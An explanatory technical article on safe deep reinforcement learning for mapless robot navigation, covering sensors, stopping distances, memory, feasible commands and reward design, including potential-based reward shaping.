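# Safe deep reinforcement learning for mapless robot navigation: collision avoidance, reward design and transfer from simulation to physical robots

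## How a robot learns to reach a goal without a map

In mapless navigation, a robot moves to a goal using only its current sensor readings and the goal's position relative to the robot, without planning a route on a map. In the learned version, a neural network called the policy steers the robot. At each time step, which lasts a fraction of a second, the network receives distance readings, the robot's velocity, and the distance and direction of the goal. It outputs the velocity at which the robot should move next. Engineers usually train the network by trial and error in a simulator, because collisions during training would damage a physical robot. They then copy the network to a physical robot, and much of the research concerns whether it still avoids collisions there.

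Suppose a small wheeled robot is moving forward at 0.3 m/s. Its lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions, reads 0.6 m ahead and to the left, and 3 m to the right. The goal is 4 m away, 20 degrees to the left. A sensible policy would slow the robot to something like 0.15 m/s and turn it right, temporarily away from the goal, because an obstacle blocks the direct path. At the next step, the policy receives new readings and outputs a new command, without the robot storing a route or a map of the room.

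The same scheme can be used on other kinds of robots. On a legged robot, a separate controller converts the commanded velocity into joint movements, as *Stand, Walk, Navigate* (2025) describes for a four-legged robot with wheels. *Parallel Distributional Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mapless Navigation of Terrestrial Mobile Robots* (Kich, Kolling and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier applications to drones and to a vehicle that moves between air and water.

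### Navigating with a map

The established alternative is to plan routes on a map. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework that many research and commercial robots run. Typically the robot first drives through the building while software assembles its laser scans into a floor plan, a process called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). A localisation program then estimates the robot's position on the plan. A common one, AMCL, compares new scans with the walls on the plan.

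The software then lays a grid called a cost map over the floor, usually with cells 5 cm square. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255 for how undesirable it is to drive there, with 254 for an obstacle and 255 for unknown space. The walls come from the stored plan, and live laser readings add whatever has appeared since. The software then raises the numbers in cells near obstacles so that routes stay clear of them.

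Two planners use this grid. A global planner searches the grid for the best route to the goal. Macenski and colleagues tested the ROS default on 1,000 random start and goal pairs in a 10,000 m² map, and it took about 61 milliseconds per route. A local planner turns the route into motion. One long-established local planner, the dynamic window approach, takes many velocities the robot could reach almost immediately, calculates the short path each would produce, scores those paths and sends the best velocity to the wheels. *APPLV* (2026) still includes it among four representative local planners.

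A mapless policy outputs a forward speed and a turning rate, as the local planner does. The policy therefore replaces the cost map and both planners with a single calculation.

The case for navigating without a map rests on two drawbacks of map-based navigation, both identified in *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tai, Paolo and Liu, 2017). Building and updating the map takes time, and the method depends on a dense, precise laser. These drawbacks are less decisive than they sound. A map-based robot still avoids a chair that is missing from its map, because the live laser marks the chair on the grid. It also doesn't strictly need a map in advance, because SLAM can build one as the robot moves. *CLASH* (2025), a system that follows spoken-style directions through buildings, used a learned policy for local driving in simulation but switched to SLAM and ROS planning on the physical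 robot. The paper cites earlier evidence that the learned policy transferred poorly.

A planner with a map can also rule out a dead end before the robot enters it, while a robot whose policy uses only current sensor readings has to drive in to find out. *Autonomous Navigation System for Library Service Robot Based on Unitree Go2 Edu* (2026) notes that purely reactive planners can oscillate in narrow indoor spaces, so its library robot combines a global planner with the dynamic window approach.

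### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving a numerical score, called the reward. At each time step, the system gets an observation, takes an action and receives a reward. For a mapless robot, the observation is its distance readings, velocity and goal position, and the action is a velocity command. The policy is the rule that determines the action from the observation. An episode is one run, which ends when the robot reaches the goal, collides or runs out of time.

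Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come in the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 for reaching the goal 100 steps from now adds about 3.7 to the return, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A penalty of 10 for a collision five steps from now subtracts about 9.5. The collision therefore affects the return more than reaching the goal does, even though the designer made the reward and the penalty the same size.

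The return becomes known only when the episode is over, which is too late to help the robot choose. Most algorithms therefore train a second network to estimate it. The action-value, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, use the Bellman equation to learn it. On average, the equation says,

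Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and the next action. After a step, the algorithm compares the two sides and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. If the step ended in a collision there is no next situation, and the right-hand side is just the penalty. Over many updates the penalty spreads backwards. The action that caused the crash acquires a low value, then the action that led to that position, and so on until the estimates fall well before the wall. An untrained policy drives almost at random and crashes often, and those crashes supply the data for this process.

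*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), one of four algorithms that recur in the navigation literature. DQN estimates a value for every action on a fixed list and picks the action with the highest value. It also stores past steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, so each step can be used in many updates. Velocity is continuous, so DQN can handle it only if the designer divides it into a fixed set of options. Lillicrap and colleagues counted 2,187 combinations for an arm with seven joints and three settings per joint. A wheeled robot has only two numbers to set, so a fixed list is feasible, though the resulting motion can be jerky.

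Lillicrap and colleagues proposed deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) so that a robot could choose from a continuous range of commands instead of a fixed list. One network, the actor, outputs a command, and another, the critic, estimates the command's value and shows in which direction to adjust it. Random noise added to the commands makes the robot try new actions. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) reported that small changes in DDPG's settings could ruin training. Its soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for succeeding. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from freshly collected runs and removes the incentive to change the policy much in any one update.

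All four are model-free, meaning they learn from experience without building an explicit model of how the robot moves. This makes them easy to apply to a new robot but limits the guarantees anyone can give about the policies they produce.

### The 2017 Turtlebot experiments

Tai and colleagues did the founding study of this approach, and believed they were the first to use deep reinforcement learning for continuous control of a real wheeled robot in navigation. Their robot was a Turtlebot, a low research platform with two driven wheels. They kept only ten beams from its laser scan, spread over the half-circle in front. The full input was 14 numbers, with two more for the robot's previous velocity and two for the goal's distance and direction. They reasoned that such sparse laser readings would look much the same in a simulator as in a real room, and that cheap range sensors could one day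 supply them.

The policy network had three layers of 512 units. It output a forward speed between 0 and 0.5 m/s and a turning rate between −1 and 1 radian per second, or up to about 57 degrees per second in either direction. The robot could not reverse, because the laser did not cover the area behind it.

The reward had three parts. The robot received a positive reward for coming within a set distance of the goal and a negative reward, the collision penalty, when its shortest distance reading fell below a threshold. Either event ended the episode. At every other step, it received a progress reward equal to a constant times the reduction in its distance to the goal since the previous step. For example, a robot whose distance to the goal fell from 4.00 m to 3.95 m would receive 0.05 times the constant, while one that moved farther from the goal would receive a negative reward.

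Tai and colleagues used a version of DDPG that gathers experience in one process while the networks learn in another. On a pendulum task, separating the two yielded almost four times as many samples per learning step. Training on the navigation task took 800,000 steps and almost 20 hours on a single graphics card.

They trained one policy from scratch in each of two simulated 10 by 10 m rooms, Env-1 and Env-2. Obstacles stood closer around the robot's starting point in Env-2. Each policy then ran five times through a simulated course that neither had met in training, with ten goals in sequence. Both finished without a collision. The only warning sign was that the policy from the sparser Env-1 steered less smoothly.

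In preliminary trials on the physical Turtlebot, the Env-1 policy could not complete the task; Tai and colleagues do not say whether it crashed or got stuck. The Env-2 policy, with no training on real data (zero-shot transfer), drove the robot through a cluttered office to every goal in sequence without touching anything. It sometimes had difficulty in narrow gaps, where it turned the robot on the spot until a way through appeared, a manoeuvre it had learned without anyone programming it.

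The two policies had the same network and reward, and neither failed in a simulated test, but they behaved quite differently on hardware. The only planned difference between them was how crowded their training rooms were. Tai and colleagues attribute the better result to the closer obstacles in Env-2. That is plausible, but they trained only one policy per room, so the difference could also have come from variation between training runs.

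Tai and colleagues also compared their policy with Move Base, the map-based planner at the centre of the original ROS navigation software. In the office, they gave Move Base the same ten beams as the policy and filled in the missing directions by statistical interpolation, up to 810 readings. Move Base misjudged the narrow passages and needed human help. This shows that the policy made better use of ten beams than a planner designed for hundreds, but not that it outperformed Move Base with a full laser scan. They ran Move Base with a full scan only in simulation, where the learned policies took more winding paths.

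They suggested that the robot's path wound because the policy had no memory. The same ten readings can occur in two different places, and a policy with no other information must respond the same way in both. They still recommended a map for large and complex environments. Their stated aim was a low-cost planner for robots such as robot vacuum cleaners.

Later studies kept the basic design but varied the details. Kich and colleagues, for instance, gave the network readings from 24 beams spaced 15 degrees apart around the robot, plus the goal's distance and angle. The network again output a forward speed and a turning rate.

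### Where the goal's position comes from

"Mapless" describes only the planner. The policy takes the goal's position relative to the robot as one of its inputs, and another system has to supply it. Tai and colleagues got the robot's position from AMCL, which needs a map of the building. Nine years later, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the same with two wheeled robots in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, a study of how to handle collisions during training. They mapped each test area but used the map only to work out where the target was. Their legged robot needed no map because it measured its position from a radio beacon placed at the target.

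Simulation hides this dependency because a simulator can report the exact position of everything in it. Even benchmarks for camera-based navigation often avoid the problem by giving the robot a GPS-and-compass signal, as *Macro-Action Topological Navigation under Noisy Localization using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

If the localisation program places the robot 30 cm to the left of its true position, even a perfect policy will stop 30 cm from the true goal. Kich and colleagues counted a run as successful when the robot came within 25 cm of the goal, so this run would fail even though the robot's own data showed an arrival. The laser readings remain correct, so the policy can still avoid the furniture. But if the false goal lies inside a wall or a table, the goal data will keep directing the robot towards an obstacle, which never happened in training with valid goals. A trial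 that relies on a good map for localisation therefore tests obstacle avoidance under favourable conditions, and gives little evidence of how the robot would perform in an unmapped building.

### Three meanings of "safe"

When researchers call a learned navigation policy safe, they may mean that the robot has few collisions during training, that it has few collisions after training, or that it is guaranteed not to collide under stated conditions. A policy can be safe in one of these senses and not in the others.

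A robot can crash often during training and still learn a policy that works. In the Turtlebot study, the robot in crowded Env-2 had more collisions during training than the one in Env-1, but its policy was the one that worked in the office. In a simulator, a crash uses up only computing time, and more crashes may give the robot more to learn from. Crashes matter more once the robot learns on real floors. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), a study on simulated navigation tasks, accepted some safety violations during training to encourage exploration, then adjusted a parameter for the final test and recorded fewer. Published scores tend to cover only the finished policy. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) found that the usual benchmark measures either ignore safety during training or give only a general impression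 of it.

A low collision count describes only the runs that were tried. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) grades safety claims on three levels. At the lowest level, the method encourages the robot to respect a safety limit, for example by reducing its reward when it breaks the limit. At the middle level, the limit holds with at least a stated probability, and at the highest it always holds. The collision penalty in the Turtlebot study belongs to the lowest level, because a policy may still lead to a collision if the expected gain is large enough or if its value estimates are wrong.

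Even the middle level can be a weaker guarantee than it seems. Suppose a method keeps the robot clear of obstacles with probability 0.999 at each time step. If failures are independent, the chance of completing a 200-step run without a violation is 0.999^200, or about 82%. It therefore matters whether a stated probability applies to a step, a run or the whole of training.

Safety guarantees generally require some knowledge of how the robot moves. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) found that most methods with a model of the robot's motion offer strict guarantees, while model-free methods offer probabilistic ones. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that keeps a set of motion models consistent with the data so far and permits only behaviour that satisfies the safety limits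 in every model. They prove that the robot stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they ran the method on physical robots. The proof assumes regularity conditions that a real robot may not meet.

Every guarantee depends on assumptions of this kind, as Brunke and colleagues stress. For a mapless robot, the most fragile is often the assumption that it will work in places similar to those where it trained. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) identifies a mismatch between these places as one way a policy can come to break its safety limits, and notes that it can be infeasible to visit every possible situation during training.

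## Choosing what the robot senses and how fast it may move

A policy can avoid a collision only by luck if the robot is moving too fast to stop within the distance it can sense, or if the obstacle produces no sensor reading. The designer therefore helps determine which collisions training can prevent by choosing the sensors, the top speed and the commands available to the policy before training begins.

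### Stopping distance

A robot does not brake the moment an obstacle comes into view. The sensor has to deliver a reading, the software has to process it and the motors have to respond. During this delay t, the robot continues at its current speed v and covers a distance vt. It then brakes. At a constant deceleration a, it takes v/a seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it covers another v²/2a. The total stopping distance is

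d = vt + v²/2a

A delay of 0.14 s is realistic. Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026), in *NavRL++*, allowed for delays of up to 0.1 s in sensing and 0.04 s in carrying out commands. With that delay and braking at 2 m/s², the distances are:

| Speed | Covered during the delay | Covered while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.07 m | 0.06 m | 0.13 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.14 m | 0.25 m | 0.39 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.28 m | 1.00 m | 1.28 m |
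| 3 m/s | 0.42 m | 2.25 m | 2.67 m |

At 0.5 m/s, the Turtlebot's speed limit, the stopping distance is tiny compared with the 10 m range of the laser that Tai and colleagues used. Faster robots have less room to spare. NavRL++ cuts off its distance readings at 4 m, so that distant obstacles have less influence on the policy. A robot moving at 2 m/s can stop well short of a wall 4 m away. If a person is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, however, the person covers 1.7 m in the 1.14 s that the robot takes to stop, so the two need 3 m between them. If the policy also updates only five times a second, the person may come into range just after a reading. The extra 0.2 s uses up another 0.7 m, which leaves about 0.3 m of the 4 m.

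Corners and doorways shorten the view further. The formula can be turned round to give the highest speed from which a robot can stop within a clear distance d:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

If a doorway hides everything more than 0.5 m ahead, this speed is 1.16 m/s. The dynamic window approach, the map-based local planner described earlier, uses a similar rule. Patel, Kumar and colleagues (2020) state it in *DWA-RL* as a forward speed of at most √(2ad), which ignores the delay and permits 1.41 m/s. With a delay of 0.14 s, a robot travelling at that speed would still be moving at about 0.9 m/s when it hit an obstacle 0.5 m ahead.

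A low speed limit is the simplest protection, but a robot that slows down in tight places can safely go faster elsewhere. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) tested a simple controller in simulation that follows a planned path at a fixed speed. Its success rate was 96.8% at 1 m/s, 61.7% at 1.5 m/s and 24.9% at 2 m/s. Their learned policies could go as fast as 3 m/s and still succeeded in at least 90% of runs on average, because they slowed down before tight passages. Since the simple controller could not slow down, the comparison is better evidence for adjusting speed than for learning. A lower limit is also not always safer. In NavRL++, cutting it from 2 to 1.5 m/s lowered success among moving obstacles from 88% to 81%.

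### Gaps between lidar beams

The gap between two lidar beams grows with distance. At distance r, beams separated by an angle θ are 2r sin(θ/2) apart. Tai and colleagues used ten beams to cover 180 degrees, so neighbouring beams were 20 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of about 0.35 m at a distance of 1 m. NavRL++ spaces its beams 10 degrees apart, which leaves about 0.17 m at the same distance.

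A chair leg 4 cm wide fits easily into either gap. At 1 m it spans only 2.3 degrees, so with beams 20 degrees apart there is roughly a one in nine chance that a beam hits it. The gap narrows as the robot approaches, but it does not shrink to 4 cm until the leg is 12 cm from the scanner, which is too close for the robot to stop from 0.5 m/s. A robot 35 cm wide with the scanner at its centre would already have hit the leg.

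The Turtlebot's laser could have detected such a leg, because it took a reading every 0.33 degrees, which leaves gaps of about 6 mm at 1 m. But the software passed only ten of those readings to the policy. Turning partly compensates for this by sweeping the ten beams across the gaps between them, which may help explain why the Turtlebot hit nothing in the office. However, a policy without memory retains no information about the leg once the beam has passed.

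Min-pooling is a safer way to shorten a scan, and *IPAPRec* (2021) describes it as common practice. The software divides the scan into sectors and keeps the shortest reading in each. If any of the original beams hits a chair leg, the leg stays in the input, though the policy no longer receives its exact direction. But openings can disappear. From 2 m away, a doorway 0.8 m wide spans 23 degrees. With 20-degree sectors, every sector that covers the doorway usually also includes part of the door frame, so the doorway looks blocked until the robot gets closer.

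More readings do not always produce a better policy. According to *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026), earlier policies for small racing cars used 20 rays and gained nothing from more, while an attempt with 1,080 rays in another simulator did not produce an adequate model-free policy. But a racetrack has long, continuous walls that 20 rays can hardly miss, so these results are weak evidence about a room full of chairs. *Learn to Navigate Maplessly with Varied LiDAR Configurations* (2020) tested seven scanner set-ups in three simulated scenes. Its policies succeeded in about 90% of runs with every scanner that took readings 1 degree apart or closer.

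The scale of the distance readings matters as well as their number. *IPAPRec* points out that a small change in a short reading can require a completely different manoeuvre, while the same change in a long reading hardly matters. One remedy is to give the network the logarithm of the distance. *RangeNav* (Foo Enze, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses log(1 + r), where r is the distance in metres. On that scale, the difference between 0.3 m and 0.5 m is about seven times as large as the difference between 9.3 m and 9.5 m.

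### Obstacles outside the scan

A planar lidar measures distances in a single horizontal plane. If the scanner is 20 cm above the floor, it detects the legs of a table but not the tabletop at 70 cm, so a tall robot may drive its upper body into the edge. It also misses a shoe or a doorstep below the plane, and a staircase leading down looks like open floor.

Scanning in three dimensions helps, but not always. *Safe-VLN* (2023), a study of robots that follow directions in everyday language, found that replacing a 2D lidar with a 3D lidar at a height of 1.5 m improved collision avoidance. At 1 m, the 3D lidar made navigation worse even though it provided more information about obstacles. The study suggests that measurement errors in its reconstructed 3D lidar data caused this.

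Glass causes a different problem because laser light may pass through it, reflect away from the scanner or return too weakly (Guo, Lin and colleagues, *GlassGuard*, 2026). A glass door can then look exactly like an open one. In *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025), a drone's standard perception system missed a glass door and planned a path straight through it, though the researchers did not let the drone fly that path.

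GlassGuard finds glass with a camera and locates the pane using laser returns from the surrounding frame. It then adds artificial wall points to the scans that the planner receives. On a wheeled robot that drove 2.1 km through nine building-scale scenes, the version with a panoramic camera covered 85% of the glass. A misplaced pane marks free floor as blocked, so the software compares each pane's orientation with the camera image and removes panes that later observations contradict. Another option is ultrasound, which *Saranga* (2026) used on a palm-sized drone to detect walls of clear plastic film that even a 76–81 GHz radar missed.

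A robot that cannot sense the area behind it can hit obstacles when it reverses. The Turtlebot avoided this problem by never reversing. Jestel and colleagues left a 90-degree blind sector at the rear and limited reversing to 0.5 m/s, compared with 3 m/s forwards. At the lower speed the robot could stop within 0.13 m, but it would not brake for an obstacle it could not detect. The limit therefore makes a collision gentler but does not prevent it, unless another sensor, such as a safety-rated scanner, covers the rear.

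A robot that cannot reverse needs room to turn round in a dead end. The robot in Jestel and colleagues' simulator is a rectangle 0.32 m long and 0.24 m wide, so its sides are 0.12 m from its centre but its corners are 0.20 m away. It can drive alongside a wall 0.15 m from its centre but would hit the wall if it turned on the spot.

Foo Enze and colleagues tested the value of a wider view by comparing a policy that used an all-round 3D lidar with one that used a forward-facing depth camera, which measures the distance to the surface at each pixel. When the robot started about 10 cm from a wall, the lidar policy succeeded in 88.9% of simulated runs and the camera policy in 80.0%, because the robot with the camera hit objects beside it as it turned. In a scene with thin and low obstacles, the camera policy succeeded more often (88.6% against 81.5%), probably because such obstacles can fall between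 lidar beams. On their physical robot, a payload box blocked part of the lidar's view, so they masked the rear 120 degrees, which left a 240-degree view.

### Comparing the inputs

| Input | What it reveals | What it can miss | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse beams | Distances in a few directions | Thin objects between beams | Very low: about 1 ms per decision on a laptop for Tai and colleagues |
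| Full planar scan | Nearly all solid objects at scanner height | Glass, overhangs, low objects | Low: Jestel and colleagues process 1,200 readings with three small convolutional layers |
| Depth image | Steps, low objects and overhangs in front | The sides and rear; surfaces in sunlight, shiny surfaces | Higher: needs an image-processing network |
| 3D lidar scan | Surroundings in all directions, even in the dark | Glass, thin and low objects | Varies widely with the network |
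| Obstacle list | Position, velocity and size of each detected object | Whatever the detector misses | Detection and tracking must run before the policy |

The amount of computation matters most during training, when thousands of simulated robots may run at once. Foo Enze and colleagues arranged each 3D scan as an image and processed it with a network of 183,000 parameters. On one graphics card, they could train 1,920 robots in parallel at 1,469 steps per second. Three networks that process 3D points directly allowed at most 96 robots and 75 steps per second.

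### What a single scan leaves out

A single scan does not show how an obstacle is moving. A person 2 m away produces the same readings whether standing still or walking towards the robot. The scan also does not show what lies behind a wall, or an obstacle that has just passed out of view. Researchers call this partial observability, meaning that the current observation lacks some of the information the policy needs to choose well.

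The simplest remedy is to stack frames, which means giving the network the last few scans together. If a stationary robot measures 2.00 m to a person and then 1.85 m a tenth of a second later, the person is approaching at 1.5 m/s. But if each reading can be wrong by 3 cm, the estimated speed can be wrong by 0.6 m/s. Measuring over half a second cuts that error to 0.12 m/s, but the robot then reacts more slowly when the person changes speed.

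Frame stacking works poorly for remembering places. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation* (Yang, Frivik and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of memory in simulated mazes, pillar fields, stairs and pits. A policy with four stacked frames reached the goal in 38.2% of runs. Replacing the stack with recurrent memory, with nothing else changed, raised success to 66.3%.

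A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them with each observation, so its memory has no fixed length. The two standard designs are the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Yang and colleagues found that both handle the order of events well but have difficulty combining views from different positions. For example, an LSTM policy failed to avoid pits that had left the camera's view. The researchers modified the recurrent unit so that it could learn how remembered observations shift as the robot moves. With the rest of the network held constant, the modified unit reached 78.9% success, compared with 63.5% for the LSTM and 61.0% for the GRU.

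They also tested a policy with an explicit local map and a record of the robot's recent path. It reached 60.4%, compared with 78.3% for their full system. The record covered about 20 m, which was too short for a maze with a 30 m corridor, where the robot drove in loops.

A long memory helps in these environments, but less in simpler ones. Jestel and colleagues compared three stacked frames with a GRU. The GRU raised success in mazes from 70.3% to 81.0%, but among scattered obstacles it scored slightly lower, 98.7% against 99.7%. On a physical robot in a maze-like arena, the policy with stacked frames drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal, while the GRU policy entered it once and then found the way. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) tested both kinds of recurrent memory in a drone policy that used sparse lidar to fly through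 fields of 100 to 300 obstacles. It kept the version without memory after weighing performance against the computation required.

An attention network instead takes in a fixed window of recent history and learns which moments in it matter. The one in NavRL++ covers the last two seconds. Before any fine-tuning, it roughly halved the abrupt changes in commanded velocity compared with a network that had no history, but its success rate was slightly lower, 90.5% against 92.9%. Longer windows also need more computation, which Yang and colleagues note grows with the square of the number of frames.

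With explicit tracking, the policy does not have to infer how obstacles move. *NavRL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same system, detects moving obstacles, matches them from one frame to the next and estimates their velocities with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction of each object's motion with the new measurement. The policy receives these velocities as input. Stationary obstacles vary too much in shape to be listed as individual objects, so the policy receives them as distances along rays. If the detector misses a walking person, the policy gets no velocity for that person, who appears at best as a stationary obstacle.

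A very small memory can also be useful. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores the robot's last eight positions and treats them as virtual obstacles, which discourages the robot from retracing its path.

### Which commands the policy can give

A policy can choose from a fixed list of velocities or from a continuous range. Most of the systems above use a continuous range, which gives smoother motion, but a list lets software examine every option before the policy chooses.

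Either kind of policy can command a motion that the robot cannot carry out. A Turtlebot with a maximum angular acceleration of 2 rad/s² needs one second to go from turning right at 1 rad/s to turning left at 1 rad/s. If the policy reverses its command every tenth of a second, the robot will reach neither turning rate. Patel and colleagues examined an existing learned policy in a simulated crowd and found that 61% of its turning commands were outside the range the robot could reach.

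Their own method, DWA-RL, lets the policy choose only from velocities the robot can reach within a short interval Δt. A robot moving at speed v that can accelerate or brake at a can reach speeds from v − aΔt to v + aΔt. At 0.5 m/s, with an acceleration limit of 2 m/s² and an interval of 0.1 s, it can choose forward speeds from 0.3 to 0.7 m/s. The software calculates the range of turning rates in the same way and takes k values from each range, which gives k² pairs. For each pair, it simulates the resulting path and calculates two costs, one for coming close to obstacles and one for ending far from the goal. It repeats the obstacle calculation with the obstacles' positions at several recent moments, so the costs reflect their motion. It then sorts the pairs by total cost, and the policy picks one.

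Every command is therefore feasible but not necessarily safe. The original dynamic window approach first discards velocities from which the robot could not stop in time. DWA-RL gives them a high cost but leaves them in the list, so the network can still pick one.

Patel and colleagues ran 50 simulated trials per scene. In a scene where walls hid pedestrians, DWA-RL succeeded every time, against 90% for the dynamic window approach and 76% for the earlier learned policy. In the densest crowd, DWA-RL succeeded in 40% of trials, against 30% for the dynamic window approach and 31% for the earlier policy. Its five extra successes over the dynamic window approach could easily be chance, and a 40% success rate is far too low for use among people. The feasible commands may not be the main reason for the improvement, because DWA-RL also has a new reward for passing behind moving obstacles. Without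 that reward, its success rate in the scene with hidden pedestrians fell to 64%, below that of the earlier learned policy.

Later designs handle the robot's speed and acceleration limits in other ways. In NavRL, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each direction of motion, and the software scales it to a maximum speed set by the user. The user can change this maximum without retraining, but the command can still change abruptly. Gu and colleagues include the robot's maximum speeds and accelerations in the observation, so the policy can account for them when choosing a command. *TransNav* (2026), a system for drones, outputs a short sequence of accelerations instead of a velocity and replans as new obstacles appear. Limiting these accelerations prevents sudden jumps in the commanded velocity.

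## Writing the reward: goal, progress and collision penalty

Among the collisions that the robot's sensors and speed limits allow it to avoid, the reward determines which ones the policy learns to avoid and how much extra time the robot takes to do so. The designer writes the reward as a formula that the simulator evaluates at every step. Small changes to the numbers in this formula can make it optimal for the robot to stand still, or to take a one in three chance of a crash to save a few seconds.

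### The standard parts

Most rewards for mapless navigation combine four parts. An arrival bonus defines the task, and a collision penalty discourages crashes. An untrained robot seldom reaches the goal by chance, so a progress reward gives it feedback at every step. A step cost, which is a small deduction for each time step, discourages delay. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used all four to train a Turtlebot 3 with seven lidar beams. At each step the robot received

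r = 3(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − 0.001

where dₜ is its distance to the goal after step t. It also received 1 for arriving and lost 1 for colliding. If the distances are in metres, a robot that moves 5 cm closer to the goal earns 0.15 for progress and loses 0.001 for the step.

Three other papers use rewards that follow the same pattern with different numbers. *DRL-VO* (Xie and Dames, 2023) and *DenseCAvoid* (2020) both deal with robots in dense crowds. Jin, Nguyen and colleagues trained a robot to move among pedestrians using only a planar laser in *Mapless Navigation among Dynamics with Social-safety-awareness* (2019).

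| Reward | Arrival | Collision | Progress or distance | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues | +1 | −1 | +3 per metre gained | −0.001 per step |
| Xie and Dames | +20 | −20 | +3.2 per metre gained | −20 for a timeout; nearness, turning and heading |
| *DenseCAvoid* | +20 | −20 | +2.5 per metre gained | +10 at intermediate waypoints; nearness and turning |
| Jin and colleagues | +10 | −10 | −0.01 per step × share of the starting distance still to go | Nearness; intrusion on pedestrians |

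All four make the arrival bonus and the collision penalty equal in size, but the size of the penalty relative to the progress reward varies. The penalty cancels the reward for only 33 cm of progress in the work of Amir and colleagues, compared with 6.25 m in that of Xie and Dames and 8 m in *DenseCAvoid*. A collision usually also ends the episode, so the robot loses any reward it could still have earned, although Wang and colleagues let the robot drive on after some crashes.

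### Progress rewards and the shaping theorem

A progress reward is a form of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Careless shaping can change what the robot learns. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, collecting a reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

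Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which intermediate rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that expresses how promising the situation is. For a step from s to s′, the added reward must be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Without further assumptions about the task, no other form of added reward has this guarantee. The reason is that the potentials of intermediate situations cancel over a run. What remains changes the value of every action in situation s by the same amount:

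Q_new(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the ranking of the actions stays the same.

In navigation, an obvious potential is the distance to the goal with a minus sign, multiplied by a constant k. The theorem then calls for an added reward of k(dₜ₋₁ − γdₜ). The usual progress reward is k(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ), which is the same only if γ = 1, that is, without discounting. Otherwise the two differ by

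k(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) = k(dₜ₋₁ − γdₜ) − k(1 − γ)dₜ

The last term penalizes every step in proportion to the remaining distance to the goal. With k = 3 and γ = 0.99, a robot 4 m from the goal receives a penalty of 0.12 per step, which is 120 times the explicit step penalty in the reward of Amir and colleagues. This implicit penalty encourages the robot to hurry, but it also grows when the robot moves away from the goal, even if the only route there requires it.

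Suppose the robot has driven into a dead end and stands at a wall 1 m from the goal. To reach the goal, it must retreat until it is 4 m away and then approach by another route. If its distance changes by 5 cm per step, the retreat takes 60 steps and the approach 80. Without discounting, the robot loses 9 on the retreat, gains 12 on the approach and receives 1 on arrival, for a total of about 3.9 after step penalties. With γ = 0.99, it loses 6.8 on the retreat but gains only 4.5 on the approach, which comes later. Arrival adds 0.25, and the total is about −2.1. Standing at the wall forever loses only 0.1 in step penalties, so the best policy is to stay there. If the designer uses 3(dₜ₋₁ − 0.99dₜ) instead, leaving is better again, because both choices receive the same total from shaping.

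*GLST* (2026), on navigation through a chain of goals, describes a similar problem in which a robot may first collect nearby progress rewards even when its observations already suggest that the direction is poor.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that shaping changes the return of an N-step episode by γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the robot does, but the final potential Φ(s_N) depends on where the episode ends. To guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy, the designer has to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, whether the robot has arrived, crashed or run out of time.

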